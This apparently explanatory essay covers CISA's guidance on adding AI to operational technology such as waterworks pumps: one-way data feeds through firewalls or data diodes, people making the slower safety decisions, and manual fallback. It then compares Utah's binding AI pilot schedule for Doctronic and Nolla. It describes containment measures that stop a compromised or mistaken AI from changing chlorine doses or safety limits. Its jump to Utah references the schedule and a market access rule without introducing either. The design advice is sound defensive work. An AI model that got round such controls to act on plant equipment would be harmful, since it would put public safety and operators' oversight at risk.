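Operational technology is the equipment that runs physical processes, such as pumps, turbines and production lines. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which advises operators on adding AI to this equipment. One recommendation is to send the AI the data it needs without giving it a lasting connection back into the plant.

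Imagine a waterworks that uses AI to predict when its pumps will fail. Every minute, a program inside the plant copies the latest readings to a server between the plant's network and the office network, and the AI reads them from that server. A firewall rejects any connection to the plant's network that starts on the AI's side. A stricter design uses a data diode, a device with a light source at the plant's end of a cable and only a light sensor at the other end, so no signal can travel back.

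If an attacker takes over the AI, or the AI makes a mistake, the worst it can do is leak the readings or give bad advice. Bad advice still matters because an operator may follow it, as an Amazon engineer did with guidance from an outdated wiki.

This arrangement is inconvenient because the AI can't adjust a pump at three in the morning, and an operator has to read each recommendation and enter the change by hand. An engineer could open the firewall for a supplier's remote repair and forget to close it. A diode's protection should weaken more slowly, since somebody would have to install new equipment to get around it.

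### Safety decisions and manual operation

The CISA guidance also calls for people, not language models, to make safety decisions. Automatic devices still have to handle emergencies that are too fast for a person. If rising pressure will burst a pipe in two seconds, a simple automatic valve has to release it, and plants used such devices long before they used AI. People can make the slower decisions. Suppose a wrong dose of chlorine would take 40 minutes to reach the first customer, and an operator needs ten minutes to check the AI's recommendation against a second sensor. The operator has plenty of time to decide, as long as the AI cannot change the dose itself or alter the limit at which the automatic valve opens.

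The third recommendation is that operators should be able to run the waterworks manually if the AI fails. This requires both a switch and enough people on each shift who know how to run the pumps without the AI, and they lose that skill if they never use it. The plant could run one shift a month by hand, which would reduce efficiency somewhat but reveal missing instructions before an emergency. If managers cut the night staff because the AI seems to make them unnecessary, the plant loses its fallback even though the written procedure still exists.

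The Australian Signals Directorate's later guidance is stricter about which tasks to give agents, recommending only low-risk ones. A waterworks that followed both documents could let an agent summarise maintenance records but not set the chlorine dose.

### Binding terms and voluntary advice

Utah can enforce its schedule. It can end a pilot at any time, and the Division of Professional Licensing, which regulates physicians, must sign each agreement alongside the AI office. The published terms also let outsiders compare what a company promised with what it reports. The market access rule is binding too, but it lets brokers choose their own limits, while Utah must approve the benchmarks for each pilot.

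There is some evidence that the schedule works, but it is limited. Doctronic did not move to phase two simply because time had passed, and the state made the criteria harder to meet. Some other terms have been more flexible. The state received two monthly reports in about three months and found them in "substantial compliance", and it agreed with the company to postpone collecting some data on costs and public health. Doctronic's own physicians supplied the figures on agreement, though the state has begun an independent review. For Nolla, two months is too short to show whether the state will hold back the later stages if the results are poor.

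The AI office also has two aims that can conflict, since the legislature asked it both to protect the public and to foster innovation. The medical board has no duty to foster innovation, but it can only advise. A stronger arrangement would require the board's consent before a pilot moves to the next stage.

It is hard to establish whether industrial operators follow CISA's guidance, because it does not require them to report how they connect AI to their equipment. As a result, there are no figures to compare with Utah's monthly reports. An engineer who wants to refuse a direct connection can still cite the guidance as an authority. But if a manager overrules that engineer to save money, the operator does not have to tell CISA unless another regulation requires it.
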